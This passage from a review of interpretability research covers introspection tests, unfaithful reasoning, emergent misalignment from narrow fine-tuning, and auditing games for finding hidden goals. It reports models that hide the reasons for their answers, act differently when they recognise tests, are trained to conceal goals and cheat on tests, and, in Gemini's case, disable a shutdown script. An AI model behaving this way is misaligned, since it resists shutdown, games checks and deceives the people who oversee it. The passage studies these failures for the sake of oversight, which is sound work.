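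Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey injected the concept at a suitable layer and strength. Other models did worse. Even in successful trials, we can verify only that the model detected the concept and named it correctly. The model also called the thought "overly intense", but it may have made that up. Lindsey does not claim to have shown the fourth requirement directly, and he calls the ability "highly unreliable".

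Such a success rate is meaningful only when compared with control trials, because a model that outputs "yes" 20% of the time with or without an injection is not detecting injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, with a prompt stating that half of the trials are controls. It scores detecting an injection separately from naming the concept, so a lucky "yes" does not count as a correct identification.

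Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how an intervention can distort a model's account. He forced Claude Opus 4.1 to begin a reply with the irrelevant word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected a representation of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It evidently used its earlier activations to answer, which is a form of introspection, and this led it to a false conclusion about where the word came from.

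These results limit what open-model surgery can reveal about deception. Suppose that an honest model fails to report an intervention 80% of the time, in line with the detection rate above, and that a deceptive model never reports one. If a researcher starts with a 10% suspicion that the model is deceptive and it reports nothing, the probability rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%

A missing report is therefore almost no evidence of deception. The method would be more informative if models could introspect more reliably, but Lindsey points out that this ability might also help them deceive.

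### Stated reasons and hidden ones

Outside artificial experiments with injected concepts, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may take it as a record of how the model reached the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. A model that switched to the hinted option had probably relied on the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Lindsey cites a related failure in which models inaccurately described the internal mechanisms they used to do arithmetic.

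These failures can happen without any intention to deceive. A model may leave out the hint because its training never rewarded mentioning it, or describe the school method of addition because that is how people describe addition. The effect on a pupil is similar to that of deception, since the explanation is fluent and wrong. The figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better or worse.

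Kim and colleagues also rely on models cooperating. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as a chance for people to catch up before such problems could get worse.

Kim and colleagues reply that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a model that successfully deceives people. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, and conversation for teaching people and helping them use AI in everyday life. This division is sensible, but a user can't tell from the conversation alone whether the model is cooperative or whether its account of itself is correct. Conversation is safest when the learner can check the lesson independently, as a chess player can by trying a move against a strong opponent. A learner can't check a model's account of its own motives this way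 unless someone also examines the model's internals.

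## From findings to tools for interpretability and oversight

Kim predicted that a science of models would supply principles for tools. Research on emergent misalignment is a good test of this prediction because several groups have tried to turn their findings into tools. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations.

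### A bad habit that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Each answer in the training data contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, while a model trained on secure code did not.

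The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

One of the original control experiments gave an early clue to the cause. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, the trained model passed the standard tests. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, not only from the code itself.

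OpenAI researchers then showed that the effect was not specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score that was higher for bad answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspected that training was activating something the model already contained.

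### The search for an internal cause

To find it, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's middle layer. For each feature j, they calculated

Δ_j = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

on 44 test prompts, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then tested these features by steering, adding each feature's direction to the activations at a strength that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misbehave. Subtracting them reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

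The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice favours any change that makes bad advice more likely, including strengthening a villainous character. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations. Consistent with this explanation, some of the reasoning models rewarded for bad answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

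Steering alone would be weak evidence for this account, since an intervention can switch on a pathway the model does not normally use. The account is more convincing because fine-tuning itself increased the feature's activation and subtracting the feature reduced the misbehaviour. A feature found by studying misaligned models could still be a by-product of their misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random directions.

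In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components involved. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) by how far each one pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top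 five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

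The random sets show that undoing part of the fine-tuning does not by itself explain the reduction, but the experiment used only nine prompts and one small model.

### Detection

Wang and colleagues proposed using persona features as an early warning of misalignment. Among the models they examined, the increase in the toxic-persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had ranked the features using nine of those misaligned models.

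In a more informative experiment, they trained models on good and bad examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic-persona feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad data, when the behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

Later work suggests that the signal at 5% was not a false alarm. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The models misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled the insecure code examples. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. The feature may therefore have detected a real fault that the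 standard questions missed. The two teams mixed in different harmless data, so confirming this would require measuring the feature in models like Dubiński's.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes related tools based on persona vectors, directions in activation space that represent character traits. The dot product of such a vector and the activations at the last token of a prompt (h · v) predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer, before the model starts writing. Developers can also use the vectors to flag training examples that are likely to change a model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

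### Repair

The simplest repair, which doesn't require knowing about personas, is more training on good examples. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%.

The repair may also be less complete than it looked. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code. Training on secure code might work better than training on general conversation, because it covers the situation in which the model learned to misbehave.

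Dubiński's team found the same weakness in inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include a statement that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as permission to cheat on a coding task. After training, prompts of a similar form could trigger misalignment, even if their meaning was the opposite.

Stopping training earlier is another repair that needs no interpretability. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, testing them at regular intervals during training. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. In the seven runs that led to misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

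The result of 2 out of 12 applies to insecure code and is not a general rate, since training on bad medical or financial advice misaligns much smaller models, including Haseeb and Tahir's. "Before it appeared" means only that the difference from a model trained on secure code was not yet statistically significant. Under adversarial prompts, one of the early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained one, so early stopping may sometimes hide the problem too.

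Some repairs do use the internal findings. In CAFT, a method by Casademunt and colleagues, a person picks out unwanted concepts among a model's SAE features, and these are removed from the activations during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein report that CAFT reduced misalignment about tenfold in the two models its developers tried, and they acknowledge that it preserved task performance better than early stopping. But every new model needs its own SAE and someone to interpret the features. The comparison with early stopping is also indirect, because the two methods were tested on different models.

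Developers can also add the persona vector for a bad trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, which can let the model fit the training data without shifting towards that trait. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes adding a training objective to keep the model's questionnaire answers close to the original model's when it plays various characters, but this has not yet been tested.

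### What the science added

Trial and error could have produced the two simplest repairs, retraining on good data and stopping early. It would have been much less likely to produce an alarm that goes off while the model still passes every standard test, because developers would have had no visible failure to learn from. The findings about the model's internals also explain why training on car advice can lead a model to talk about crime, and they suggest which training examples to look for.

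Wang and colleagues write that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did. They also say their case was easy, because the fine-tuning was short and they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could readily reproduce it. To test the method without this knowledge, they repeated the first step using the training data instead of prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic-persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased most. An auditor would have had to recognise their importance within that list, and would still have needed to know what to look for to test whether they caused the misbehaviour.

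### Should research start from a task?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed for a nearly complete account of how networks compute. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a proxy task, an objective test on current models where success would indicate progress on that problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning. They may also explore without a task for a limited time, often two weeks, but must then show that their findings help with something measurable.

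The team's best argument is that researchers easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations, and later concluded that it had learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks, where they often performed worse than simpler methods.

The DeepMind team's main example of a useful result comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an unexpected misbehaviour rate of 0% in alignment tests, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features worked no better than a direction obtained by a simpler method. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%.

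Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers got it to comply every time by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, without needing to examine its internals.

Critics reply that nobody can know in advance how a major discovery will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before developing their theories. If researchers pursue only projects with a foreseeable benefit, they may never develop the deep understanding that these critics think safe AI requires.

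The DeepMind team concedes the most important insights may come from undirected work, and wants some researchers to continue it. But it thinks too many researchers already do undirected work, because they enjoy it. Citing Newton and Darwin also doesn't show how often such research succeeds, because it leaves out the curious people whose work led nowhere.

Research on emergent misalignment gives each side some support. Researchers developed SAEs before anyone knew about emergent misalignment, as the critics would expect of basic research. But the SAEs proved useful once researchers had a specific behaviour to explain and a test for it, as the pragmatists would expect. The pragmatists' case would be stronger if tools chosen on proxy tasks went on to detect different faults in newer models, and the critics' would be stronger if a finding made without a task in mind led to a tool that beat the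 best task-driven one.

Barez and colleagues list six orientations in the field, including the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The others include studying how mechanisms form during training and using AI systems to do the interpreting.

### The case for a theory of deep learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more ambitious than either side. They want a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", and hope it will be to interpretability what physics is to biology.

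Some researchers argue that the main obstacle to understanding neural networks is complexity, because nothing about the training process is hidden. Researchers know the network's architecture, data, objective and weight-update rule, and they can measure every quantity and repeat any experiment.

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is emerging. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and to limiting cases, such as infinitely wide layers, that make the calculations manageable. They also cite simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws, which describe how error falls as models and datasets grow. Researchers have learned to separate the effects of settings such as the size of each weight update from the rest of training, and have found behaviours that recur across very different networks.

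Developers already use some principles from this work. Scaling laws help them decide how to allocate computing power, and other results let them tune settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. But so far, these principles help people train models more than explain them. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in everyday practice, and compare the situation to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. Like the history of aspirin, that comparison shows that engineers can make a lot of progress without a theory.

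A theory of training could help with oversight by predicting failures. For example, it might predict from a model's size and training data when emergent misalignment will begin, which Schreiber and Goldstein could find only by testing successive checkpoints. But the theory mainly describes averages and other aggregate quantities, so it may not reveal whether a particular model has a hidden goal.

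### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective related to exploiting errors in its reward, and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams discovered it. DeepMind's team praises the study but points out that the auditors could search a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and people who have learned the answer cannot play the same game again.

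In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game with different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

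The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling (choosing the first words of the answer), with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
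| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools work because a model trained to keep a secret when answering as an assistant may reveal it when writing something else. This finding comes from studying how models behave, and none of the three tools examines the model's internals. Most of the gain came from models trained on invented documents, probably because completing a text resembles that training.

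The five tools that used model internals, including SAEs and steering, helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. The tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stronger training, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

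In one case, the auditor discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with the help of SAE features about regulation, compared with 1 of 16 without them. However, this was one of the 12 models the researchers had used to tune their tools. Prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15 attempts on the same model.

A tool can find the right evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap and attribute to three causes. First, the auditor often failed to use tools properly, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, some tools distracted the auditor. For example, models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they did not have, which the auditor then investigated. Third, the auditor sometimes saw relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. In one model that cheated on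 programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of test cases, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding.

A stronger auditor might use the tools better, so these success rates could soon be out of date. The researchers also warn that hidden behaviours created by brief fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training.

### Automated interpreters

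Other agents try to explain a model's components instead of looking for hidden behaviour. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that other researchers had already analysed. The agent ran its own experiments and described what each component did. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, but the team found several problems with using this comparison to evaluate the agent.

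The published answers can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but on a broader sample of text it attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. The agent may also remember the answer. Claude could recite the published circuit for the task about Mary and John, including the head numbers. To test how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues blended its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially only when the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the blend. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, although memory may have helped it when there was less noise.

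Comparing only the final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. A simpler system that answered in one step from a fixed set of results scored about as well as the agent, even though it could not test its hypotheses.

As an alternative, the researchers propose a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change therefore serves as a distance between the heads. For each head, the silhouette score is

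s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. A good grouping has an average score close to 1. For GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The test assesses how well the heads are grouped, but a good grouping can still come with a wrong description of what each group does.

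In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs. Their agent had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles and work out what each program did. With the best language model for each measure, it identified 83% of the programs and chose the right role for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Its written descriptions of the components were less accurate, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

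With the stronger language models, the agent's first hypotheses were usually reasonable, and it failed mostly at testing them, because its test plans were incomplete or its code did not run. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AuditBench auditor had more trouble forming the right hypothesis, perhaps because it had to consider everything a model might do, while Khan's agent received a small circuit and examples of its behaviour.

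### Design principles

The table lists principles that a designer could apply today, with the evidence for each. "Strong" means a proof or consistent results from several studies support the principle. "Moderate" means controlled experiments support it, but only for a few models or tasks. "Weak" means the evidence is only correlational. A principle can have strong support even if no one has shown that the resulting tool is better than the alternatives.

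| Principle | Finding behind it | Tool that follows it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn the effect of a small change to the input, make the change and run the model | Complete and linear attribution scores cannot reliably predict such effects (Bilodeau and colleagues) | Repeated runs with one feature varied | Strong: a proof, with matching results on eight datasets |
| Try every explanation method on a network that lacks the supposed mechanism | Random networks can produce convincing saliency maps, SAE features and probe results | Comparison with null models | Strong for the need; effect on later tools unknown |
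| Test a tool with the people or agents who will use it | Good medical models gave users little help, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often did not help the auditor | Auditing tools in which a helper model writes the prompts | Strong for the need; moderate for the tool |
| Test a repaired model in situations that resemble the bad training data | Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment after three kinds of repair | Pairs of test prompts with and without such cues | Moderate: several datasets, mostly from one team |
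| Compare a model's internal features before and after training | Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues found that bad data strengthens persona features | Early warnings based on persona features; CAFT | Moderate: several models, but a fault that was already known |
| Choose where to edit a model by trying edits | Tracing a fact hardly predicts which layer to edit (Hase and colleagues) | Trial edits at several layers | Moderate: two models of at most 6 billion parameters |
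| Give users something they can check | People rejected more wrong answers when checking was easy or the model gave sources | Advice that comes with a goal or a source | Moderate: few tests in professional work |
| Give the AI only the parts of a task that it does better | Studies that divided the work tended to have better results (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Workflows that assign each part to the person or the AI | Weak: a correlation across studies |
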